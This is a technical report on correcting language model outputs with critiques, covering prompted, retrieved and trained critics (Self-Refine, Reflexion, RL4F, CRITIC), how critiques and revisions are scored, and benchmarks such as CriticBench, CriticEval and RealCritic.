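# Trained, retrieved and prompted critiques for correcting language model outputs

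## Correcting an output with a critique: the loop and where critiques come from

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use such models to write plans, summaries, answers and computer code, and the models make mistakes in all of these. One way to correct a mistake is to give the model a written comment on its output, called a *critique*, and ask for a new version, called a *revision*. The *task model* writes the first output and, in most set-ups, the revision too. The *critic* supplies the critique, and may be a second model, a searchable store of old comments, or the task model itself given a different instruction.

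In their survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023) class correcting an output with a critique as post-hoc correction. It starts once the output is complete, and the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training that determine its behavior) don't change. The alternatives are to correct the model during training or to steer it while it is writing.

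*RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the process with a plan for putting soap in a dishwasher. The task model's plan is to open the dishwasher door, grab some dish soap, and put the soap in the dispenser. But the dispenser is shut, and no step opens it. The critique reads: "One cannot put soap in the dispenser without first opening it." The revised plan adds "open dispenser" as the third of four steps.

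A person wrote that critique. It comes from a dataset that Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021) built in *INTERSCRIPT*. They showed crowd workers a machine-written plan beside a reference plan and asked which was worse and why. They paid $15 an hour and estimated about two minutes per plan, so one worker's comments on a plan cost roughly 50 cents. That is affordable for a dataset but impractical for a deployed model that answers continuously, so most of the research concerns critiques obtained without a person in the loop.

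### The four operations

Here x is the input, y is an output and c is a critique. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) splits the work of correcting an output with a critique into separate operations, and Akyürek and colleagues adopted four of them.

| Operation | Input | Output | In the soap example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | x | y | From the goal to the three-step plan |
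| Critique | x, y | c | From the goal and the plan to the sentence about the dispenser |
| Refine | x, y, c | new y | From the goal, the plan and that sentence to the four-step plan |
| Direct refine | x, y | new y | From the goal and the plan to another plan, with no hint about the dispenser |

Direct refinement, in which the model revises its output without a critique, serves as a control. A model may add a missing step to a plan on its second attempt without help, so an improvement over the first output doesn't show that the critique helped. Comparing the critiqued revision with a directly refined output can show this. Akyürek and colleagues implement the control by keeping the prompt the same and replacing the critique with the fixed sentence "Improve the answer."

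Saunders and colleagues also define two yes/no judgements: whether an answer contains a flaw, and whether a given critique is valid and helpful. The first is needed to decide whether to ask for a critique, because their critique operation always produces a complaint, even about a perfect answer. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, instead include this judgement in the critique itself, which contains an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".

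That verdict also turns the sequence into a loop. Each revision goes back to the critic for a new critique and is revised again until the verdict is "correct". Other systems stop after a set number of rounds. More rounds are not always better, because each one can spoil an output that was already right.

All of this requires a task model that can act on a critique. In the *RL4F* experiments, only the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, could do so, and earlier work had put the threshold at roughly 50 billion. That figure is now outdated, since the task model in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) revises its own drafts with only 8 billion parameters. Size still matters, though. When Kim and colleagues gave a smaller and a larger model the same critique of the same draft, the larger one followed it more closely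 and improved the text more.

### What counts as a critique

Feedback on the soap plan could also be a score, such as 6 out of 10, a preference label marking the better of two plans, or a finished correction, which would be the four-step plan itself. A critique identifies the fault and leaves the repair to the task model. The trained model in *CriticGen* (2026) writes a score, a reason, a revision suggestion and a refined answer in one go. This report counts the reason and the suggestion together as the critique.

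Scores fit easily into training and into ranking candidate outputs, as Pan and colleagues note, but they carry little information about how to repair an output. Kim and colleagues make the same criticism of preference labels. A score or a preference label can rank two responses, but neither shows which aspect failed or what edit would help.

Detailed feedback can be hard to use as well. Xie and colleagues tested this on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, with the open-source programming model Qwen2.5-Coder. The model solved 7.88% of the problems at the first attempt. When it revised its programs after seeing the raw results of running them against tests, the figure rose to 8.97%. When it first wrote a critique on the basis of those results and then revised, it reached 11.76%. Both arrangements drew on test results, so the gain seems to come from turning an error message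 into an account of what to change. (The second arrangement also gave the model more text in which to reason, and that may account for part of it.)

There is no sharp line between a critique and a finished correction. For a plan in which someone irons a shirt while wearing it, the *INTERSCRIPT* data contain an edit command (remove the step "put the shirt on"), a description of the fault (the shirt is still on your body), and an explanation about burns simple enough for a five-year-old. The explanation requires the task model to infer more than the edit command, which leaves almost nothing to infer, but it also applies to other plans involving hot objects, so it is a better candidate for reuse.

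### Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

There are three common ways to get a model to write critiques, or to do any other task.

In *few-shot prompting*, the user places a few worked examples before the request, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. To get a critique, the user gives examples that each contain an input, an output and a critique. To get a revision, the user also includes the corrected output in each example. Akyürek and colleagues wrote three such examples by hand for the planning task but could fit only one for summarisation, because the passages filled the model's input limit.

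*Supervised fine-tuning* does change parameters. It starts from a model that has already learned from a large body of text and continues the training on pairs of inputs and desired outputs. For a critic with parameters θ, the training maximises the average of

log p_θ(c | x, y)

over a collection of human-written critiques, where p_θ(c | x, y) is the probability that the critic gives to the critique c after reading the input and the output. In the soap case the critic reads the goal and the three-step plan, and each training step makes the human's sentence about the dispenser a little more probable. This is imitation. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the sentence leads to a good revision.

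In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces an output, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable, so the model doesn't need example answers to imitate. A critic's reward can be based on the revised output. The critic writes several critiques of the soap plan, the task model, which only has to return text, revises the plan using each one, and a program compares the revised plans with a reference plan. Training then makes the critiques that led to better plans more probable. Xie and colleagues maximise the expected value of R(new y), where R is 1 if the revised program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise.

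Most possible critiques don't help improve the output, so a critic trained with reinforcement learning from scratch would seldom earn a reward. Xie et al. and Akyürek et al. therefore both use supervised fine-tuning first, then reinforcement learning.

### Three sources, by what each one needs

A *prompted critic* needs a prompt and a capable general-purpose model. *SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses the same model throughout, with separate prompts for the first output, the feedback and the revision. Its examples encourage the model to give feedback that names a concrete action and the exact phrase to change. This approach is quick to set up, but a model that left the dispenser out of the soap plan may well overlook it again when reviewing the plan.

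A *retrieved critique* is feedback that somebody wrote about an earlier case. It requires people who have commented on past errors, a store of their comments and a way to search it. *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) keeps a table that pairs each question GPT-3 misunderstood with the user's clarification. When a new question comes in, the system looks for a similar earlier one and adds its clarification to the prompt. A filter can discard clarifications that do not apply. The method relies on the sensible assumption that a given model makes similar errors on similar inputs, but the lookup compares only the questions and does not inspect the current output.

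Suppose the store has no entry about dispensers, but has one that Tandon and colleagues wrote for a different plan, saying that nobody can walk through a doorway without first opening the door. A search might return this entry for the soap plan because both plans involve a door. The task model would then have to apply the point about doors to dispensers. It could just as easily apply it to the dishwasher door, which step 1 already opens, and so leave the plan unchanged.

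A *learned critic*, a model trained to write critiques, needs varying amounts of data and compute before it can write anything useful. Akyürek and colleagues had 253 training examples for planning and 14,230 for summarisation. Xie and colleagues needed no human critiques, but they did need programming problems with working tests, and they kept 18,820 of 26,443 problems after removing the unsuitable ones. Unlike a stored comment, a learned critic's critique is based on the actual output, and unlike a prompted model, the critic is trained specifically for the job.

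In this literature, "retrieval" can also mean looking up evidence before writing a critique, as in *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023). To check a factual answer, the model writes a search query, reads a short extract from the top web page and then comments on the answer. For a mathematical problem, it runs the program it has written. An *evidence-based critic* like this would check the soap plan by searching for the dishwasher's instructions. It retrieves material about the present output and writes a new critique, whereas a memory of the *MemPrompt* kind retrieves a finished comment about some other output. *CRITIC* needs a few worked examples and no training, so it is a prompted critic with tools.

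### Why leave the task model alone

Some researchers train the task model directly on good critiques, but many prefer to keep it fixed and work only on the critic.

People often correct a model's outputs because they can't change the model itself. The parameters of many leading models are closed to outsiders, who can only send and receive text. Some companies have sold fine-tuning as a service, but it is becoming less available. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used the company's self-serve fine-tuning lost the option on May 7, 2026, and the remaining active customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Models with openly available parameters don't have this restriction, so the case for correcting their outputs instead of retraining them rests on other grounds.

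One reason to train a separate critic is that it takes less compute than fine-tuning the large model. The critic in *RL4F* has 770 million parameters, while the GPT-3 model it critiques is more than 200 times larger. Fine-tuning the large model would also produce a separate copy of it for each task. Some of the saving is lost when the critic is used, because a corrected output takes at least three generations (predict, critique, refine) instead of one.

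Fine-tuning can also damage abilities unrelated to the task. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that scores for general capabilities, such as following instructions and understanding several languages, fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning. But *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) describes a method that adapts the size of the training steps to the model's current error, and reports 93% less forgetting on average with about the same performance on the new task. The side effects are still a reason for caution, though a weaker one if that result holds up elsewhere.

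A separate critic can also work with a task model it wasn't trained with. Xie and colleagues trained theirs with Qwen2.5-Coder as the task model, then used it unchanged to guide the stronger GPT-4o. Keeping the task model fixed also makes experiments easier to interpret, because if only the critic changes between two runs, the critic probably explains any difference in the revisions.

The drawback of training only the critic is that the task model does not improve. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics* trains the two in alternation, on the grounds that feedback suited to an early version of a model may be redundant for a later one. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) pairs critics and web page generators saved at different points in training. Using a later critic or a later generator improved the revised pages, whichever version of the other it was paired with. The newest pair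 scored highest, at 41.5, compared with 38.4 for an early pair.

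## How a critique is scored

That last comparison scored the revised web pages, so it measured the critiques only indirectly. A researcher can also grade a critique directly, before anything is revised, and the two kinds of score can disagree completely.

A score based on the revised output can misjudge the critique. In *RL4F*, Akyürek and colleagues built a sorting task from deliberately spoiled word lists. In one example, the task is to alphabetize *mug, greek, book, house*, the spoiled list is *book, greek, house*, and the critique is "The word mug is missing." That critique is true and specific, and a sensible grader would give it full marks. But if the task model adds the word at the front and returns *mug, book, greek, house*, the list is still wrong, and a score based on the revision gives the critique nothing. If the critique had instead been "The words are out of order", which is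 false, a task model that responded by sorting the original four words again might well get the right list, and the critique would earn full marks.

The quality of a revision depends on both the critique and how the task model uses it. People who read critiques to judge an output need the critiques to be accurate. For an automatic correction system, the revision score matters more because the goal is a good revision, as long as a control such as direct refinement shows how much the task model would have fixed without the critique.

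### Grading the critique itself

The easiest part of a critique to grade is its verdict. Where an answer key exists, a program can check whether the critic was right to call an output correct or incorrect. This ability is called *discrimination*, and the usual measure of it is an F1 score. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *CRITICBENCH*, build theirs from two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that really are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong outputs that the critic flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

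F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and a critic flags 30 answers, including 15 of the wrong ones. Its precision is 15/30 = 0.5, its recall is 15/20 = 0.75, and its F1 is 0.6. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) instead defines F1 as the harmonic mean of the critic's accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. Here those are 65/80 and 15/20, so the same critic scores 0.78. Xie and colleagues compute one F1 for passing programs and another for failing programs, then average them. F1 scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers define F1 the same way.

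The *CRITICBENCH* version also has an odd property. In that benchmark 51.63% of the answers are wrong, so a critic that calls every answer wrong has a precision of 0.5163 and a recall of 1, which works out at an F1 of about 68 out of 100. When Lin and colleagues gave their models worked examples, only GPT-4 did better than that, at 86.04. The next best model scored 63.98. (Under the *Stepwise Think-Critique* definition, a critic that flags everything gets zero.)

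A critique can also be poor even when its verdict is right. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people rate critiques from the *CRITICBENCH* test. The verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but 26.0% of all critiques had a right verdict and poor content. Another 14.6% had a wrong verdict but a high rating, so grading by verdict alone would have misjudged about two critiques in five.

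To grade the content, researchers need something to compare it with, usually a critique by a person. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, work with models that read two responses, write a critique of both and name the better one. With only two options, such a model can easily pick the right response for bad reasons, and training on the choice alone would reinforce those reasons. So during training, an auxiliary model lists the key points that a good critique of this pair should contain, having learned from human critiques what such points look like. Another model labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, precision is m/(m + e), recall is m/(m + u + e), and their harmonic mean comes to

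Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If the list has five points, a critique that covers three and omits two scores 6/8 = 0.75. One that covers three, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/9 = 0.67, so a misstatement lowers the score more than an omission does. False claims about anything outside the list do not lower the score.

For the final evaluation, Li and colleagues use a score that also penalizes superfluous claims. GPT-5.5 turns the human feedback into a checklist of three to seven items, splits the model's critique into separate claims, and scores every pairing of a claim with an item from 0 to 1. A program then matches claims to items one to one to maximize the total, M. The final score is 2M/(a + h), where a is the number of claims and h is the number of checklist items. They average it only over cases in which all the compared models chose the right response, so that it reflects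 the models' reasons and not their choices.

With Gemma3-12B as the base model, the method scored 19.36 out of 100 on this measure, against 14.96 when trained without the keypoint reward. Even the higher score looks low, probably in part because a text can have many faults worth mentioning, and two people wouldn't list the same ones either.

Li and colleagues also borrow a measure from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) that covers only core arguments, which are reasons strong enough to justify the choice on their own. The model's core arguments agreed poorly with the human ones (an F1 of 0.5 or less) in 17.14% of right choices with the full method and in 25.81% without the keypoint reward. The tasks and definitions differ from those in *RealCritic*, but in both works a sizeable minority of right verdicts came with poor reasons.

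The remaining option is to have a judge grade the critique. *CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has GPT-4 rate critiques from 1 to 10, using a human-checked reference critique that counts as an 8. The rank correlation between GPT-4's ratings and human ratings was 0.66 with the reference and 0.47 without it, compared with 0.79 for the average human rater. Many evaluations use a model judge without any reference, which on these figures was considerably less reliable, at least in 2024.

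A high rating doesn't guarantee a useful critique. On mathematics and programming tasks, critiques by the open model InternLM2-20B had an average rating of 7.53, just below the 8.00 for human-checked critiques. Lan and colleagues then had the same model revise answers using each set. Only 10.33% of the revisions passed when it used its own critiques, compared with 50.50% when it used the human-checked ones. A critique can apparently be rated nearly as high as a human-checked one and still miss the point that would have fixed the answer. The human-checked critiques had an advantage, though, because GPT-4 drafted them with access to the correct answers, and some of them may have given the answer away.

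### Scoring the revision

The choice of measure for a revision depends on the task.

| Task | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries and plans | ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L | Overlap with a reference text in single words, in pairs of neighbouring words, and in the longest run of words that appears in both in the same order, gaps allowed |
| Summaries and plans | BERTScore | How close each word is in meaning to its nearest counterpart in the reference, using numerical representations of words in context |
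| Summaries and plans | BLEURT | The output of a model trained to predict how people would rate a text against a reference |
| Sorting | Exact match | 1 if the list equals the correct list, otherwise 0 |
| Sorting | Edit distance | The number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the list into the correct one |
| Code | pass@1 | The share of problems for which a single submitted program passes all the tests |
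| Mathematics | Answer accuracy | The share of final answers that agree with the answer key |
| Open writing | Judge score | A rating, or a win rate against another text, from a model or a person |

ROUGE is quick to compute, and Akyürek and colleagues reward their critic with the mean of the revision's three ROUGE scores. But a plan that can't be carried out can still score highly, as the soap example shows. Not counting "the", the correct plan has 13 words, and the faulty plan is the same text without "open dispenser". The faulty plan's ROUGE-1 is 0.92, its ROUGE-2 is 0.82 and its ROUGE-L is 0.92, for a mean of 0.88. If the task model reads the critique but adds "open dispenser" as the last step instead of the third, the mean rises to 0.89, even though the dispenser is still closed when the soap goes in. A correct plan in different words, with "unlatch the compartment" for "open dispenser",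 would lose points.

BERTScore and BLEURT penalize such rewording less. But a text can be close in meaning to the reference and still be false. In one of Akyürek and colleagues' summaries, the model wrote that a man named Michael "was betrayed by his father Bill". The critique was that Bill wasn't Michael's father, and the corrected summary replaced "father" with "friend". The error is in one word, so correcting it will hardly change a score that averages over the entire summary.

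The choice between these metrics can also reverse a conclusion. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) used them to compare aesthetic critiques by nine models with critiques by people, with the agreement among the people as the baseline. All nine models scored above this baseline on BLEURT and on a similarity score computed from whole-text representations, but none did on ROUGE-L or BERTScore. The paper treats the apparently superhuman scores as a measurement artefact. That seems right, since every model's whole-text score was roughly 0.6, which is what texts on the same topic get whether or not they agree.

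The measures for sorting are exact but have quirks. The spoiled list *book, greek, house* needs one insertion to become correct, so its edit distance is 1. The revision that puts *mug* at the front has a distance of 2, because the word must be deleted and reinserted at the end. By this measure, the task model made the list worse by following the critique. Exact match gives both lists zero, so it doesn't measure partial progress.

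For code, pass@1 is only as reliable as the tests, because a program can pass a thin set of tests and still fail in use. Li and colleagues therefore evaluate on HumanEval+, where a program must pass extra tests as well as the original ones. Like exact match, pass@1 gives no partial credit, so a critique that leads to the repair of two bugs out of three scores zero.

Answer accuracy in mathematics doesn't measure whether the reasoning was sound. Lin and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 look for correct answers that rested on faulty reasoning, and settled disagreements by hand. The answer key or the question itself may also be wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), specialists reviewed 56 challenges from the physics benchmark CritPt and found errors in 21. They repaired 19 and discarded the other two. When an item is faulty, a critique that steers the model towards the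 right answer may be scored as harmful. This matters more as models improve, because faulty items make up a growing share of the apparent mistakes.

Open-ended writing has no answer key, so researchers rely on judges, usually models. Judges tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so Li and colleagues have each pair of texts judged in both orders and average the results. Judges also tend to prefer longer texts, so a revision may win merely because it adds material.

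*CriticGen* judges revisions by comparing each revised answer with the original on one item of a scoring rubric and recording whether the answer improved, stayed the same or got worse. Its trained model improved 73.17% of answers and made 6.72% worse, while an untuned Mistral-7B improved 56.71% and made 27.42% worse. These counts would not reflect damage to qualities of the answer outside that rubric item.

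### Correction share and regression share

A single accuracy figure after revision can conceal a good deal of damage. Two further numbers bring it out. The *correction share* is the share of all test items that go from wrong to right, and the *regression share* is the share of all test items that go from right to wrong. Together they account for the whole change:

accuracy after = accuracy before + correction share − regression share

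In Xie and colleagues' experiments on competitive programming, the task model started at 7.88%. When it critiqued its own programs, it corrected 2.30% and spoiled 1.82%, so it ended at 8.36%. Supervised fine-tuning produced a critic with much better discrimination, with an average F1 of 68.55 compared with 61.19 before training. Its critiques led to more corrections, 3.52%. They also led to more regressions, 3.03%, and accuracy ended at 8.36% again. By one measure the training had worked well and by the other it had achieved nothing. (Xie and colleagues' text describes these shares as fractions of the initially wrong and the initially right programs, but the numbers only add up as fractions of all programs.)

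A regression share of 3.03% sounds small. But only 7.88% of the programs were right to begin with, so the revisions destroyed more than a third of them. To compare critics across task models with different starting points, it helps to use conditional probabilities. Xie and colleagues do this with a model in which an output is always in one of two states, right or wrong. Let p_cc be the chance that a right output stays right after a round of critique and revision, and p_cw the chance that a wrong output becomes right. If a proportion p of the outputs is right now, the proportion after the next round is

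p_next = p × p_cc + (1 − p) × p_cw

The first term counts the right outputs that survive and the second counts the wrong ones that the revision fixes.

Take a task model that gets 10% right and a strong critic with p_cc = 0.9 and p_cw = 0.3. After one round the proportion is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. After another it is 0.36 × 0.9 + 0.64 × 0.3 = 0.516. The gains shrink because there are fewer wrong outputs left to fix and more right ones to spoil. They stop when the two flows balance. Setting p_next equal to p gives the limit

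p* = p_cw / (1 − p_cc + p_cw)

which is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 here. With a weaker critic, p_cc = 0.7 and p_cw = 0.15, the first round gives 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.205, and the limit is 0.15/0.45, or one third.

The limit doesn't depend on the task model's starting accuracy, so critique helps a model that starts below the limit and harms one that starts above it. The weaker critic doubled the accuracy of the model that started at 10%, but it would lower the accuracy of a model that starts at 50% to 42.5% in one round. A report that a critic "helps" therefore means little without the task model's starting accuracy.

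The model also covers the case in which critique contributes nothing, which occurs when p_cc equals p_cw. The new output is then equally likely to be right whether the old one was right or wrong, as if the task model had answered from scratch.

The main simplification is that both probabilities are the same in every round and for every item. Xie and colleagues' results allow a rough check. Accuracy started at 7.88%, and in the first round their critic trained with reinforcement learning had a p_cc of about 0.89 and a p_cw of about 0.05. If those values had held, accuracy would have reached 15.0% after two rounds and 17.8% after three, but the measured figures were 14.18% and 15.15%. The most likely reason for the gap is that the easy mistakes are corrected first, so p_cw falls in later rounds and the formula's limit is too high.

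### CriticBench, CriticEval and RealCritic

Two benchmarks share the name CriticBench. Luo and colleagues described one in 2023, with three reasoning tasks. Lin and colleagues published the other in 2024, and the F1 figures above come from it. It has about 3,800 items from 15 datasets, covering mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles, code and simple algorithmic tasks such as counting objects. Eight models wrote the answers. Lin and colleagues tested 17 models on criticising those answers, and most of the 17 also had to correct them.

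The scores are dated, since the strongest model tested was GPT-4, but two of the findings bear on how to read any such benchmark. First, the models were very sensitive to the wording of the request. Vicuna-13b flagged 22.04% of the answers as wrong when it gave only a verdict and 4.8% when it also had to write an analysis, while 51.63% were actually wrong. Second, correction scores were hard to interpret. GPT-4's corrections raised accuracy from 48.37% to 69.96%, but GPT-4 got 74.33% when it answered the questions itself, so it would have done better to ignore the answers it was correcting. Across all the models, when given worked examples, the average accuracy after correction was 46.46%, slightly below the original 48.37%.

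*CRITICEVAL*, by Lan and colleagues, is broader. It covers nine tasks, including translation, summarisation, general chat, mathematics and code, and tests 35 models on 3,608 items. The models have to criticise one response, compare two, correct a response, and grade someone else's critique. Lan and colleagues also sorted the responses by quality. Critiques of poor responses had an average rating of 5.14, compared with 4.66 for critiques of good responses. Subtle errors were the largest group in good responses (47.89%, against 8.86% in poor responses), so critiquing presumably gets harder as the task model improves. The most common failure in the critiques was missing errors.

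Lan and colleagues also compared revisions made with human-checked feedback, with the model's own feedback and with none, averaged over the models:

| Feedback | Open tasks (rating, 1–10) | Mathematics and code (pass rate, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-checked | 7.12 | 43.66 |
| Model's own | 5.48 | 13.01 |
| None | 5.16 | 14.44 |

The models' own feedback helped a little on the open tasks, but in mathematics and code it did slightly worse than a bare request to improve the answer. Without the row for no feedback, readers could still see the gap between self-critique and human feedback, but not that self-critique added nothing in mathematics and code.

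In *RealCritic*, Tang and colleagues ask a model to criticise a solution and correct it in one go. They score only whether the corrected answer is right, with no separate grade for the critique. The test has 2,093 items from eight datasets, five in mathematics and three with multiple-choice questions. About half of the supplied solutions are correct, so a model that changes nothing scores about 50%. In a separate part of the test, models criticise their own solutions.

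When the six models in the test critiqued other models' solutions, their average scores ranged from 55.1% to 65.6%, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scoring highest. When they critiqued their own solutions, five of the six ended between 1.8 and 5.1 points below their first answers. Only o1-mini improved, from 59.3% to 62.6%. On one of the mathematics sets, its first answers scored 20.1%, about half what the other models scored, and its revised answers scored 44.1%. Part of o1-mini's improvement may therefore come from repairing incomplete or unreadable answers rather than from finding errors in reasoning.

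In *RealCritic*, Tang and colleagues argue that a critique is good if it leads to a better answer. But the same model writes both the critique and the correction, so it can skip the critique and solve the problem afresh. They adjusted the prompt to discourage this and checked for it afterwards. Still, four of the six models, including GPT-4o, scored lower on correcting supplied solutions than on solving the problems directly. *RealCritic* is a good test of whether a model can turn a doubtful solution into a right answer, but it seems less good at isolating what the critique contributed. Giving the critique to a separate, fixed task model would measure that contribution better.

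Newer benchmarks test a related ability, noticing faults in a request before answering it. *RPCBench* (2026) gives models requests for recommendations that contain a false premise, without telling them to look for one. GPT-5.5 noticed the problem in 59.6% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 60.0%. When they noticed it, they scored 0.92 and 0.89 out of 1 for identifying where it was. *MMPCBench* (2026) runs a similar test on models that also read images, which raised no objection in about two thirds of the faulty cases. Models in both benchmarks often failed to point out faults unprompted. A critic in a correction loop is explicitly told to look for faults, so these low scores don't necessarily mean that a model would critique outputs poorly.

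## Critiques obtained by prompting a model

The easiest way to get a critique is to prompt a general-purpose model for one. In the simplest case, this is the same model that wrote the output. Self-Refine (Madaan et al.) takes this approach, and later papers still use it as a baseline.

### The Self-Refine loop

Self-Refine uses a separate few-shot prompt for each step. The model M first writes an output:

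y₀ = M(generation prompt, x)

It then critiques its latest version, y_t:

c_t = M(feedback prompt, x, y_t)

Finally it revises, with the whole history in front of it so that it is less likely to repeat a mistake:

y_{t+1} = M(refinement prompt, x, y₀, c₀, ..., y_t, c_t)

One of the tasks is to make programs faster. The example program adds up the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. The model criticizes the loop as slow brute force and recommends the formula n(n+1)/2. The revision is a short function that uses the formula.

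The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, usually four at most, or earlier if the feedback contains a signal to stop, such as a high enough score. When the model invents acronyms for paper titles, it also scores each one on five qualities, including ease of pronunciation. In one run, four successive versions scored 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25, because improving one quality worsened another. Self-Refine then returns a version with the highest score, which may not be the last, so the model's feedback is used to choose the final output as well as to revise it.

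### What the gains consist of

Madaan and colleagues tried the loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. These are the results for GPT-4:

| Task | Measure | First output | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | Preference rate (%) | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Rewriting a review to reverse its opinion | Preference rate (%) | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | Preference rate (%) | 30.4 | 56.0 |
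| Making code readable | Well-named variables (%) | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Writing a text around 20 to 30 given concepts | Concepts included (%) | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code faster | Programs optimized (%) | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Problems solved (%) | 92.9 | 93.1 |

Madaan and colleagues report an average improvement of about 20 percentage points across all tasks and models. That average combines two different measures. For tasks scored by preference, a judge, usually GPT-4, compared the first output with the refined one, and the two figures are the percentages of comparisons that each output won. The 49-point "gain" in conversation is the difference between those percentages, which is hard to average with an increase in the number of problems solved.

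A judge can also prefer a revision that corrects nothing. In the review task, a separate classifier found that GPT-3.5's first outputs already had the right sentiment in all cases where the target was positive and in 92% of cases where it was negative. Refinement raised the rate for negative targets to 93.6%. The judge was also asked which text was less boring, so the refined reviews seem to have won largely because they were more vivid.

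Human judgements did point the same way. In a blind comparison of acronyms, the human judges preferred the refined version in 44.59% of cases and the first version in 12.16%, with the rest tied. (The judges were the paper's own authors, though they didn't know which version was which.)

Nearly half of GPT-3.5's gain on writing acronyms came from revising without any feedback, which is called direct refinement. Its first acronyms scored 41.6, and direct refinement raised the score to 48.0. With a generic comment, the revisions scored 54.0, and with the usual specific feedback they scored 56.4. For making code faster, ChatGPT's corresponding scores were 23.9, 24.8, 26.0 and 27.5, so feedback accounts for most of a much smaller gain. On both tasks, the differences between generic and specific feedback are well within the paper's margins of error.

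Mathematics hardly improved at all. GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1% and ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%. About a quarter of ChatGPT's answers were wrong, yet in 94% of cases its feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside signal identified the wrong answers and the model revised only those, accuracy rose to 68.9% for GPT-3.5, 76.2% for ChatGPT and 93.8% for GPT-4. (An appendix describes the mathematics loop as using the correct answers to decide when to continue, without limiting this to the separate runs with an outside signal, so it is unclear how much help the ordinary runs had.)

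### Reflexion carries the critique into the next attempt

Self-Refine discards its critiques once an output is finished. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) keeps its critiques for another attempt at the same task. An actor model makes an attempt, an evaluator scores it, and the model, prompted again, writes a short reflection on what went wrong. A memory holds the last one to three reflections, which the actor reads before starting over.

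In a text-based simulation of a household, an agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. On its first attempt it takes the mug from desk 1, walks to desk 2, and tries to switch on a lamp that isn't there. It then reflects that the lamp was on desk 1, plans to go there first, and succeeds on the second attempt. With reflections the agent completed 130 of 134 such tasks over repeated attempts, while an agent that retried without reflecting stopped improving after the sixth or seventh attempt. The evaluator was a crude rule that triggered a reflection when the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 steps.

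For HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the evaluator compares each answer with the correct one, which would not be available outside a benchmark. The agent retries only the questions it got wrong, so the regression share is zero by design. GPT-4, given the relevant passages, answered 68% of 100 questions correctly at first and 80% after retrying. The reflections seem to have helped, because agents that retried without them solved none of the questions they had first failed.

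The programming experiments avoid this problem by having the model write its own tests. On the HumanEval benchmark, GPT-4's score rose from 80% to 91%, but on MBPP, a similar benchmark, it fell from 80% to 77%. Shinn and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the tests. Programs that passed every self-written test were still wrong 1.4% of the time on HumanEval and 16.3% of the time on MBPP.

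Reflexion also tested the effect of removing each part of its method on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% alone and 60% with tests but no reflections. It solved 68% with both, and 52% with reflections but no tests. Eight points is only four problems, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the mathematics result in Self-Refine. The model wrote useful explanations of failures that tests had detected, but without tests it edited programs that were already right.

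### Self-correction without the answer key

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models can correct their own reasoning, using three benchmarks on which earlier papers had reported large gains. Each model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in context, for up to two rounds. In one version, the process stopped once the answer was correct, so a right answer was never revised. In the other, which they call *intrinsic self-correction*, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

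| Model | Benchmark | First answer (%) | With answer key (%) | Without answer key, after two rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every gain in the table depends on the answer key, and such gains can be misleading. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. Replacing each wrong answer with a random untried option, without any critique, would fix a quarter of the errors in the first round and a third of the remainder in the second, or half in all. This would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, compared with the 89.7% it reached with critiques and the answer key.

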